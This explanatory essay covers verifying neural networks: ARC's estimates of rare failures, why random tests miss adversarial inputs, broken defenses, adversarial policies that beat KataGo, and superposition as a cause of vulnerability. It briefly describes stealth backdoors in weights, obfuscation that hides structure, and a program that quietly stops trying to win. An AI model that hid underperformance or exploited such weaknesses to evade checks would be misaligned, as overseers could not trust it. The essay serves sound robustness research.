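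The algorithm's advantage over sampling shrank as networks got deeper, from about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers to 10- to 100-fold with four. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd then invited outsiders to improve on these methods. Contestants could use any approach, within a limit equal to roughly 65,000 runs of the network. In the first phase, the networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed on October 17, 2026, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. ARC still expects the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling, but the results on deep networks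 don't yet support that expectation.

### Trained networks

None of these results covers trained networks. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only the low orders will miss them. ARC hopes to update an explanation after each training step so that it records which high-order cumulants matter. ARC compares explaining random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating the explanation during training to the inductive step. It expects the inductive step to be much harder.

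If that worked, developers could train a model directly against an estimate of how often it fails. A disaster that occurs once in a billion inputs may never come up in ordinary training, which would then do nothing to prevent it. Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using only their estimates of the error. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

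Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. ARC would regard success on AlgZoo, its collection of tiny trained models, as a huge milestone. One of those models has 432 parameters.

Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a computer does. But ARC also needs a way to find them that isn't much harder than training the network, and he puts the chance of that below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete.

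### Could an estimate serve as a certificate?

Even if ARC succeeds, a heuristic explanation would not be a certificate, because it can be wrong when it misses a connection, as with the three conditions that share a cause.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer accepts that heuristic arguments fail, but says that when one does, there is a better argument that would explain the failure. In practice, it is hard to know when to stop looking for that argument. One rule, from surprise accounting, is to stop when the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection that went into producing the behavior. ARC could apply this rule to its eight-input circuit because it had built the circuit itself. For a trained network, someone would have to work out the amount of selection from the training run.

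An adversary can make the problem worse by hiding structure on purpose. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If someone did this to a network's weights, nobody could efficiently find the hidden structure by studying the finished network. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. This may help a company that trains its own model, but not someone who downloads a finished network from a stranger.

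A recipient who also gets an explanation still has to trust whoever wrote it, whereas under the proof-checking schemes described earlier a certificate can come from anyone. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check whether the explanation is true. It reasons that a sound method for producing explanations would already guarantee accuracy on average over training runs. Allowing for a check would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the number of parameters, which is in the billions for a large model.

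The length of an explanation is less of an obstacle. ARC thinks it could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, but even a certificate of that size would count as compact. People would be unable to read it and judge for themselves, and would get the estimator's probabilities instead. In Christiano's example of a chess program, the estimator would give a lower probability of winning in games where the program had stopped trying to win, but would never report that it had stopped trying.

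The hardest objection to answer is that estimating a network's average behavior over a distribution does not bound its worst case. The handwritten 7 from earlier has about 10¹¹⁰⁹ permitted variants. If the network misreads a random variant with probability 10⁻¹⁸, it misreads about 10¹⁰⁹¹ of them, and an attacker needs only one. To rule out any misreading, the estimate of this probability would have to be accurate to more than 1,100 decimal places.

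ARC proposes searching for dangerous distributions as well as dangerous inputs. A developer would look for the distribution with the highest estimated failure rate, change the model to lower that rate, and repeat. Hilton compares this to adversarial training, except that the developer needs to find only a distribution in which a failure has a small chance of occurring. Christiano also expects that developers could use explanations to identify the assumptions on which a network's good performance depends, then find certain adversarial inputs by violating those assumptions. Developers could then repair weaknesses that no test had found. But they would have no guarantee about distributions they hadn't considered, and an attacker could choose one of those.

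## Why an uncertified network leaves openings for an attacker

Random tests, like estimates of average behavior, reveal little about the inputs an attacker would choose. The argument that only a certificate can rule out an attack has four premises:

1. Tests on random inputs limit only the average failure rate.
2. An attacker searches for failures instead of drawing inputs at random.
3. When inputs consist of many numbers, a tiny set of failures can lie close to most inputs.
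4. Only a statement about every input in a region rules out an attack within that region.

If all four hold, a network can pass every test and still have a weak point near almost any picture. Most of the uncertainty is about how close these weak points are, because that depends on what real inputs are like.

### What a clean test record shows

If a network's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets n random inputs all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below p once this chance falls to 5%, which happens when n is about 3/p. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. A perfect score on a typical set of 10,000 test pictures shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000.

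A test result applies only to new inputs from the same source as the test inputs, and it measures only the average failure rate. A network that fails at random on one input in a million has the same failure rate as one that always fails on a particular kind of picture that makes up a millionth of the inputs. The second network is much easier to attack, because any picture of that kind makes it fail.

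A model with a high average score can also be unreliable on individual questions. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try, and a tester asks five close variants of each question. If the model's errors are random, it gets all five variants right for only 86% of questions. If it instead fails on the same 3% of questions each time, it gets all five right for 97%. The single-try average is the same in both cases, but with random errors, an attacker who can try many variants of any question will eventually find one that fails.

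### Searching and sampling

An attacker can make very small changes effective by searching for the right ones. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 inputs, and a simple example is a weighted sum of them in which every weight is 1 or −1. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically changes by about √150,528 × ε, or 388ε. If each input instead moves by ε in the direction that lowers the sum, the sum falls by 150,528ε, which is 388 times as much.

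Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin explain in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that smooth functions respond almost linearly to small changes, so a smooth neural network responds to a small change in its input almost as a weighted sum would. A random change is nearly at right angles to the most harmful direction, so very little of it has any effect.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial and random changes on trained networks. For each picture, they looked for a small change that would alter the network's answer. If they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes with Euclidean lengths up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the first change.

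| Test pictures | Share a chosen change alters | Of these, share that any of 2,000 random changes alters: up to 2 times as large | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

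(In the first three rows each network distinguishes two classes, and the figures are medians over pairs of classes.)

A picture counts as altered here if even one of 2,000 random changes fools the network, so the chance that a single random change does so is usually much lower than the share of pictures altered. *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (Sutton, 2024) gives an example in which random noise added to a picture of a cat fooled the network 83 times out of 2,000. The noise changed some values in the picture by 1.6, more than the full range from black to white.

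Sutton and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. Suppose the boundary between two answers is flat near an input with n values, and the smallest change that crosses it has length ε. A random change of length up to δ then crosses it with a probability of at most

½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For an ImageNet picture and random changes up to ten times as long as ε, the formula gives a success probability of about 10⁻³²⁹. For CIFAR-10 and the same ratio, it gives one in ten million, so 2,000 random changes should almost never succeed. In practice, they succeeded on 41% of the attackable pictures, so the real boundaries can't be flat. The formula therefore underestimates how vulnerable real networks are to noise. The theorem explains why random changes are a poor way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't accurately predict how often they succeed.

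Random noise is more informative when it is much stronger. If the boundary is flat and noise of standard deviation σ causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is 2.33σ away. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with σ = 0.1, which puts the nearest error 0.23 away. For an input with three values, the noise typically has a length of 0.17, less than the distance to the error. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the typical length is 5.54, more than 20 times that distance.

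Ford and colleagues compared this formula with trained networks and found that it predicted the distance to the nearest known error fairly well. For one ImageNet picture, they added noise at σ = 0.08, which produced copies about 31 away from the original, and the network labeled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle". The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189.

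So a tester can learn something about small chosen changes from large random ones, but this estimate assumes a shape for the boundary. The same picture had a different kind of error at a distance of only 0.024, a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle.

### How close a rare failure can be

Suppose a network's inputs consist of independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the network fails on one in a million inputs. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to answer questions such as how far these failures can be from the other inputs.

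One possible failure set contains every input whose first value is above 4.75σ, which happens with a probability of one in a million. Half of all inputs have a first value above zero, so at least half of all inputs are within 4.75σ of a failure. By the inequality, a failure set of any other shape with the same probability also comes within 4.75σ of at least half of all inputs, so the defender can't do better than this.

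This distance doesn't depend on how many values an input has, but the input's typical length grows with that number. An input with three values typically has a length of 1.7σ, so a change of 4.75σ turns it into something completely different. With 150,528 values, the typical length is 388σ, and 4.75σ is about 1.2% of that. If the change is spread evenly over the picture, each value moves by 0.012σ.

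Making failures much rarer moves them only slightly further away:

| Probability of failure | Distance within which half of all inputs have a failure | Share of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75σ | 1.2% |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 8.8σ | 2.3% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21.3σ | 5.5% |

ARC's three-condition example had a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁸, far too low for sampling to detect. If inputs were like those in the table, half of them would still be close to an input that causes a failure.

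The bound can fail for real pictures, for example because neighboring pixels usually have similar values. As an extreme case, suppose every picture is a single shade of grey, and the shade follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A network that fails only on shades above 4.75σ has a failure rate of one in a million. But to turn a mid-grey picture into a failure, an attacker has to raise all 150,528 values by 4.75σ, a change nearly five times as long as a typical picture.

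The single-shade example also shows how the bound can understate the danger. The network may fail on pictures with more than one shade. These never occur by chance in the example, so they don't count toward the failure rate, but an attacker can easily make one.

Results from certified networks show that CIFAR-10 pictures don't fit the simple model, in which color values are independent and follow a bell curve. The values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues misclassifies 7.3% of the test pictures. Under the simple model, at least half of all pictures would therefore have a failure within a distance of 0.36. But 55.8% of the test pictures are certified to have no failure within 0.42.

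Other theorems of this kind make different assumptions about the data. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a group that require each class to be concentrated in a particular way. Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example with points on a sphere, classified by hemisphere. In high dimensions nearly all the points lie close to the equator, so a small change moves a typical point into the other class. In that example, however, the correct answer changes too, whereas a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, as people can easily see.

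Ford and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the inequality to noisy copies of one picture. Because they added the noise themselves, the copies follow a bell curve exactly. If a network gets 1% of the copies wrong, at least half of the copies are within 2.33σ of an error. In the five networks they studied, errors were nearly as far from the noisy copies as this limit allows. The inequality does not prove that errors are also close to clean pictures.

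The evidence for clean pictures is experimental. Deliberately chosen changes altered the answers on 94% and 97% of the ImageNet pictures in Sutton's table. Ordinary networks therefore have failures close to most inputs, though the theorem doesn't show that every accurate network must have them.

### Why the guarantee has to cover every input

Even if 10,000 attacks on a picture fail, the next one may succeed. Goodfellow and Papernot give the example of a network that withstands a fast attack but not one that uses more computation. A search that finds no successful attack rules one out only if the searcher can show that the search would have found any that existed, and showing this amounts to a certificate.

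A robustness guarantee can fail if the verification leaves out parts of the network that seem unimportant. Goodfellow and Papernot describe an early verifier for large image classifiers that relied on the assumption that only some of the hidden units mattered for each input. An attacker could get around its guarantee by changing the input in a way that acted through the omitted units.

Some guarantees that hold only with high probability are still useful against an attacker. For example, randomized smoothing has a small chance, such as 0.1%, of certifying a radius that is too large, but that chance depends on noise drawn by the defender, which the attacker can't control. A guarantee that holds for 99.9% of inputs is much weaker, because the attacker chooses the input.

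### Defenses that relied on tests

Researchers have broken many defenses against adversarial inputs that had only tests to support them. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine uncertified defenses from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of the defenses mainly made failures harder for the usual search programs to find. With better searches, the researchers defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen of the defenses they examined, even though most of the developers had tried to test against attackers who knew about the defense. In 2025 another group re-examined published defenses for language models and got past most of them.

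Ford and colleagues found that a simple test could have exposed some of the early failures before publication. A defense that moves errors further from an input should also help with random noise. They tested several of the broken ImageNet defenses on noisy images, and none did better than an undefended network. Mistakes in test code are another cause of failed defenses. Bastounis and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Carlini broke a defense called SABRE by correcting one line of code.

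Training a network against attacks did hold up in the 2018 study, and Ford and colleagues knew of no other method whose robustness an outside group had confirmed by 2019. So a defense can work without a certificate, but its developers' own favorable tests have been a poor guide to whether it does. The 2018 study did not cover certified defenses. They have also had failures, such as the flaws in the reference code for GloRo, but those were errors in computing the guarantee.

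### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A network that performs far better than any human on average can still fail badly against a chosen opponent. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat it, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponents could only make legal moves, and human amateurs beat them easily.

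The first opponent exploited KataGo's tendency to end the game too early, and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers then added a fixed rule that prevents KataGo from passing while the outcome can still change, which guaranteed that this failure couldn't recur. But when they trained a new opponent against the repaired program, it exploited KataGo's tendency to misjudge large groups of its own stones that form a closed ring. This opponent won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't look ahead, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

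Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair this second weakness. KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. The researchers themselves tried nine rounds in which they alternately trained an opponent and repaired the program. They also trained a new program based on a vision transformer, in case the original network design was to blame. The original opponent never beat the version with the added positions, so the first repair looked successful. The researchers then trained new opponents:

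| Program | Opponent's win rate | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, before repair | 97% | 4,096 |
| Added positions, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of repair, first new opponent | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of repair, second new opponent | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

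The repairs made attacks harder. Before them, an opponent won 72% of its games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. After nine rounds of repair, one opponent's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% at 65,536 positions.

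Nearly all the new opponents used variations of the ring. One instead found a way to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. The different rings look much the same to a human player, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them. The programs learned to handle the rings they had practiced against but did not defend well against others.

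Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed opponent takes little computation. Finding new opponents took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited how many rounds the team could run. They think a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks.

As of 2026, KataGo is still stronger than the best human players in ordinary play. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a July match in which Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world champion Ke Jie said in an August livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to play extremely badly, even after giving them a nine-stone advantage. His remark is not a controlled test, but it fits the earlier results.

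The Go experiments support the premises about testing and searching, but they provide no evidence about how close failures lie to ordinary inputs. An opponent may make any legal move, even one that takes the game far from normal play.

### Attacks outside the specification

A certificate covers only the changes in its specification, and an attacker may use others. Most certificates for pictures cover a small change to every pixel. Goodfellow and Papernot explain that researchers chose such small changes because everyone agrees that they don't alter the correct answer. The full region of inputs that ought to get the same answer is larger and has an irregular shape that nobody knows how to describe. Bastounis and colleagues mention printed stickers and specially colored glasses that fool recognition systems. These change a few pixels a great deal, so a certificate for small changes doesn't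 cover them.

Protecting a network against one kind of change can make it more vulnerable to another. Ford and colleagues took a network trained to withstand small per-pixel changes and tested it on pictures with severely altered contrast. It classified 55% of them correctly, compared with 85% for an ordinary network.

An attacker may also alter the network itself. Bastounis and colleagues describe "stealth attacks", in which someone who supplies the software changes a few weights so that the network behaves normally on a large set of test inputs but gives a chosen answer on one target input. A certificate for the original weights doesn't apply to the altered network. This attack is easier to guard against, since a user can compare the network's weights with the certified ones.

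A certificate still helps, because it rules out weaknesses within its specification and forces the attacker to find another way in. How much it helps depends on how hard the other ways are. A collision-avoidance network such as ACAS Xu takes only five numbers as input, and a specification can cover every realistic combination of them. An attacker would then have to interfere with the sensors or the software. A certificate that covers changes of up to 1/255 per color value in a photograph is much easier to get around, because a person may accept a picture with far more visible changes.

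Laws often state requirements that nobody has turned into a specification. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorized people to exploit their vulnerabilities. Bastounis and colleagues object that such general wording takes no account of the theorems on inevitable instability. The requirement also doesn't specify which changes a system must withstand or how often it may fail, and a verifier would need both.

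### Guaranteed safe AI

The problem is worst for broad aims such as harmlessness. Nobody has a formal specification of "harmless", and the harm an action causes usually depends on what happens after the AI produces its output.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to deal with this using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model or, more weakly, that the probability of harm is below some limit. Supporters argue that tests can't provide enough assurance for very powerful systems, for much the same reasons as in the four premises.

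Andrew Dickson replied later that year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objecting mainly that a proof concerns symbols, while the harms people worry about happen in the physical world. Proving that a machine won't cause a disease outbreak, for example, would require a far more detailed model of biology and human behavior than any that exists, as well as precise data about the starting conditions. Dickson also argues that a proof about a physical machine, unlike a proof of a mathematical theorem, isn't enough by itself, because someone has to inspect the machine to make sure it matches the description.

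Dickson's objection is stronger when there is an attacker. The guarantee holds only where the world model is accurate. If the model is slightly wrong in rare situations, ordinary use may never reveal the error, but an attacker could search for exactly those situations.

The objection is weaker when the surroundings are also software. A world model of a computer program can be nearly exact, and the desired behavior is often easier to state. This fits Gross's suggestion to prove things about a small program that an AI writes instead of about the AI. Engineers also have good models of some physical systems, such as electrical grids, and can state useful limits for them.

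Dickson also doubted that AI would greatly speed up formal verification in the near term. That doubt now looks wrong, because AI agents write large formal proofs in days. But those proofs concern mathematics and software, where people can state exactly what they want to prove. Writing proofs faster doesn't provide a model of biology or a definition of harm. Two years on, the dispute has narrowed to whether anyone can write adequate models and specifications. The supporters have a plausible case for limited tasks, but nobody has shown what an adequate specification would contain for a general assistant that talks to millions of people about any topic.

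### Robustness without a proof

A network can be robust even if nobody can prove it. Relusplitter, for example, makes a network harder to certify but no easier to fool. Networks trained only against attacks can also withstand more attacks than certified networks. A missing certificate therefore doesn't weaken a network, although a common cause might make some networks both hard to certify and easy to attack.

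Without a certificate, the people responsible for a network can find out less about it. Bastounis and colleagues describe a theorem about two networks that both classify perfectly, although one is stable and the other is easy to fool. For suitable data, the two networks' weights can be arbitrarily similar, so nobody can distinguish them by testing ordinary inputs or quickly comparing their weights.

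Repeated attacks by skilled people provide better evidence. If many independent groups have searched for weaknesses for years and found none, any that remain are probably hard to find. This is roughly how people come to trust ciphers, most of which also lack proofs of security. But a cipher stays the same for decades, while developers retrain or replace a neural network every few months, and each new version needs a new search.

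Repairs are hard to confirm for the same reason. When KataGo stopped losing to the original opponent, its developer could not tell whether the added training had removed the weakness or only changed its form. Researchers then trained new opponents that could beat it, which showed that the weakness was still there. If they had failed, they would not have known whether the repair had worked or their search had been too weak.

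## Whether networks that are hard to understand are easier to attack

Understanding a network better might help people defend it. For example, KataGo's developer might have been able to tell whether an attempted repair of the ring weakness had worked. A stronger claim is that something inside a network makes it both hard to understand and easy to attack. If so, more readable networks should also be more robust.

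A lack of understanding can't directly make a network easier to attack. Explaining a network doesn't change its weights, so the same adversarial inputs would fool it until someone used the explanation to change it. A link between the two therefore needs a common cause, some property that makes a network both hard to understand and easy to attack. The main candidate is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. A correlation between superposition and vulnerability wouldn't be enough evidence, because a third factor might cause both. A better test is to reduce superposition, keep everything else fixed, and see whether attacks get harder.

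### How overlapping features could help an attacker

Suppose a layer with 1,000 dimensions stores 10,000 features, each as a direction of length 1. Two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly at right angles, with an average overlap of about 0.025, ignoring sign. A feature present at strength 1 therefore changes the reading of another by only about 0.025. A ReLU with a small negative bias can remove interference of this size.

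An attacker can add up many small overlaps. If the attacker shifts all 10,000 features by 0.01, each up or down according to the sign of its overlap with a target feature, the target's reading changes by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.025 = 2.5, which is two and a half times the reading when the feature is present. Random shifts of the same size change it by only about 0.03.

The effect of overlap depends on how we measure the attack's size. Without superposition, shifting every feature by 0.01 would change the reading by 0.01, so overlap makes the layer about 250 times as sensitive if we measure the largest shift to any one feature. But those shifts have a combined Euclidean length of 1. An attack of that length could change the reading by at most 1 without superposition and about 3.3 with it, so overlap makes the layer only about 3.3 times as sensitive by that measure.

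This example assumes that the attacker can shift every feature separately. In a real network, the attacker controls only the input, and a small change to the pixels may not produce all the necessary shifts at once. However, Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the attacker can exploit interference at every layer, because errors in one layer become inputs to the next.

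### Tests on very small networks

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress features into a smaller number of hidden units and then recover them. They controlled superposition, the storing of more features than there are units, by varying how often features were absent from the data. When most features are usually absent, they rarely interfere with each other, so a network does better by storing more of them. For each network, the researchers calculated the most harmful change to an input, limiting the change's length to 10% of the average input's. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to apply this result to real networks because there are good explanations of adversarial inputs that don't involve superposition.

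Gorton and Lewis of Goodfire extended the experiment using 100 features, 20 hidden units and 30 levels of sparsity. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a temporary drop when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. One likely reason is that activating a feature pushes the reading of its opposite below zero, and the ReLU then removes the interference. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

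These experiments support the view that superposition directly makes networks more vulnerable, although changing how often features occur also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change in the data can't explain the trend, because it leaves fewer ReLUs on in networks with more superposition, which should make those networks look more robust.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, training networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. The number of features per dimension fell, and in the networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. But the robust networks resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so something else must have contributed. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried the same thing, but eliminated superposition completely only with attacks whose norm was 80% of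 the input's.

Training against attacks might reduce superposition only as a side effect of dropping features, which leaves fewer to store. Elimadi (2026) tested this in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* with the same kind of network. The data had 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. Networks trained against attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of sparsity, while ordinary networks kept all 100 at two of those levels.

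The design made this outcome likely. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, while the attacks were roughly five to seven times that long. An attacker could therefore easily overwhelm it, and a network lost little by ignoring it. Elimadi also chose the sparsity levels at which robust networks drop more features than ordinary ones. Even so, the experiment shows how fragile features could contribute to both superposition and vulnerability.

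Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which they could check the right answer after every attack. Each class has its own group of input numbers, and the right answer is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. The network squeezes the whole input into a few dimensions and then computes a score for each class. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial inputs. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer. With more classes than dimensions, accuracy under attack fell sharply:

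| Dimensions in the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures also include ordinary mistakes. Adding classes gives an attacker more wrong answers to aim for, so overlap may not explain the whole drop. Still, this is probably the clearest evidence that superposition alone can make a network vulnerable.

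Overlap also determines which inputs an attacker should change. If the current class has direction wⱼ and the attacker's target class has direction wₖ, the most efficient attack changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and wₖ − wⱼ. For example, if the current class points along (1, 0) and the target class along (0, 1), then wₖ − wⱼ is (−1, 1). A third class along (0.71, 0.71) has no overlap with (−1, 1), so the attack does not change its inputs. If the third class points along (0.71, −0.71) instead, the overlap is −1.41, and the attack strongly lowers its inputs even though that class is neither the right answer nor the target.

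A standard attack program found changes that matched this formula with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient that such programs follow, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears. The transfer of attacks between networks is more informative. When the inputs were unrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When correlations in the inputs forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks transferred. This might explain why adversarial digits made for one of Szegedy's networks also fooled a network trained on different digits.

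### Tests on image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis had no way to directly change superposition in ordinary image classifiers, so they compared versions of ResNet18 that others had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which the researchers took as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. A weaker attack raised it only to 128.

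Reconstruction error measures superposition only indirectly, because a network that ignores fine detail might have simpler activations without storing its features differently. Even if superposition did fall, the experiment changed robustness and observed superposition, so it can't show that superposition had made the original network vulnerable. Either a direct causal link or a common cause could explain the correlation.

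Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that the correlation between superposition and vulnerability to attack can reverse. They measured superposition by counting the features an autoencoder finds, weighted by each feature's share of the total activation, and dividing by the number of neurons. Four features with equal shares count as 4 features, but if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, together they count as about 1.2.

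Training networks against attacks reduced the number of features they represent by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes, but as much as doubled it on tasks with two. In networks with a single hidden layer, the number fell when the layer was narrow and rose when it was wide. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deepest ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features for defense, while a network without spare capacity has to drop some of its features.

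Their results are exploratory and depend on the quality of the autoencoders. They also used a different measure and different images from Gorton and Lewis. But if the count is even roughly right, networks can become more robust while superposition increases, so superposition can't be the only cause of vulnerability.

Stevinson and colleagues could control one layer of an image classifier directly. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and forced the information through a narrow layer just before the final scores. Widening that layer reduced the overlap between classes:

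| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack (2/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlap fell by four fifths, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. Of the pictures each network normally got right, the share it still got right under attack fell slightly, from 20% to 15%. The researchers see this as evidence that the vulnerability doesn't come from a general lack of capacity. It is also evidence that overlap in the last layer isn't the main reason these networks are vulnerable, though overlap in earlier layers may still be.

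Overlap did affect the form of the attacks. With two dimensions, it largely predicted which other classes' scores an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16. An attacker seems to exploit overlap where it exists and other weaknesses where it doesn't. Stevinson and colleagues accept that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

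No one has yet tested whether reducing the overlap between features in a real network of fixed size makes it more robust without making it less accurate. The September 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* still lists this as an open question.

### Other explanations of adversarial inputs

Several explanations don't depend on superposition, and they have different implications for whether understanding a network would help.

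In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on patterns that people don't notice, which do predict the right answer but which a small change can erase or reverse. They altered training pictures so that a network mislabeled them, then used the wrong labels to train a second network. A dog altered to pass for a cat was labeled "cat" in the new training set. The second network, trained on these apparently mislabeled pictures, classified ordinary pictures correctly, so the alterations must have contained something useful for recognizing real cats.

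On this view, a network may be hard to understand because it uses patterns that people don't recognize. Even if a researcher described every such pattern exactly, the network would be just as easy to fool. Training it to ignore them would make it more robust and more familiar to people, but less accurate, since the patterns carry real information. Fragile patterns would then make the network both hard to understand and easy to attack, much as in Elimadi's experiment. Gorton and Lewis interpret the result differently. They think the alterations activate useful circuits through interference, and that the second network learns from those circuits.

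In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) conjecture that networks learn a "false structure", a simpler rule that happens to agree with the intended one on the training data. In their thought experiment, every training picture of a fire truck has a small horizontal blue line in the corner, and no other picture does. A learner could conclude that the word for "fire truck" means a horizontal blue line, a blue line at any angle, or any line at all. All three rules would score perfectly on similar test pictures, but turning the line would defeat only the first, changing its color would defeat the first two, and removing it would defeat all three.

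If this conjecture is right, understanding a network would be very useful, because knowing which rule it has learned also shows how to fool it. A developer could then add pictures without the line to the training data. Thesing and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the false structures that real networks learn. They consider their conjecture more like a postulate in physics, which experiments can support but mathematics cannot prove.

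In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) proved that for some classification problems, training can't find a stable and accurate network even though one exists. Once developers have fixed the number and width of the layers, every network of that shape is either inaccurate or unstable, though a network of a different shape could be both accurate and stable on the same data. A tiny change to at most two input numbers makes the unstable networks fail, and the same change works on many inputs. In the proof, the networks of the fixed shape that do well have learned a feature that predicts the right answer but is itself unstable.

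The theorem applies only if the number of examples exceeds, up to a constant factor, the product of the hidden layers' widths, with one added to each width, raised to the power 1.5. For one layer of 100 units, this is about 1,000 examples. For ten such layers it is about 10³⁰, far more than anyone could collect, so the theorem doesn't show that large networks must be unstable. It also applies whether or not anyone understands the network, since even a complete explanation wouldn't make a stable network of that shape possible.

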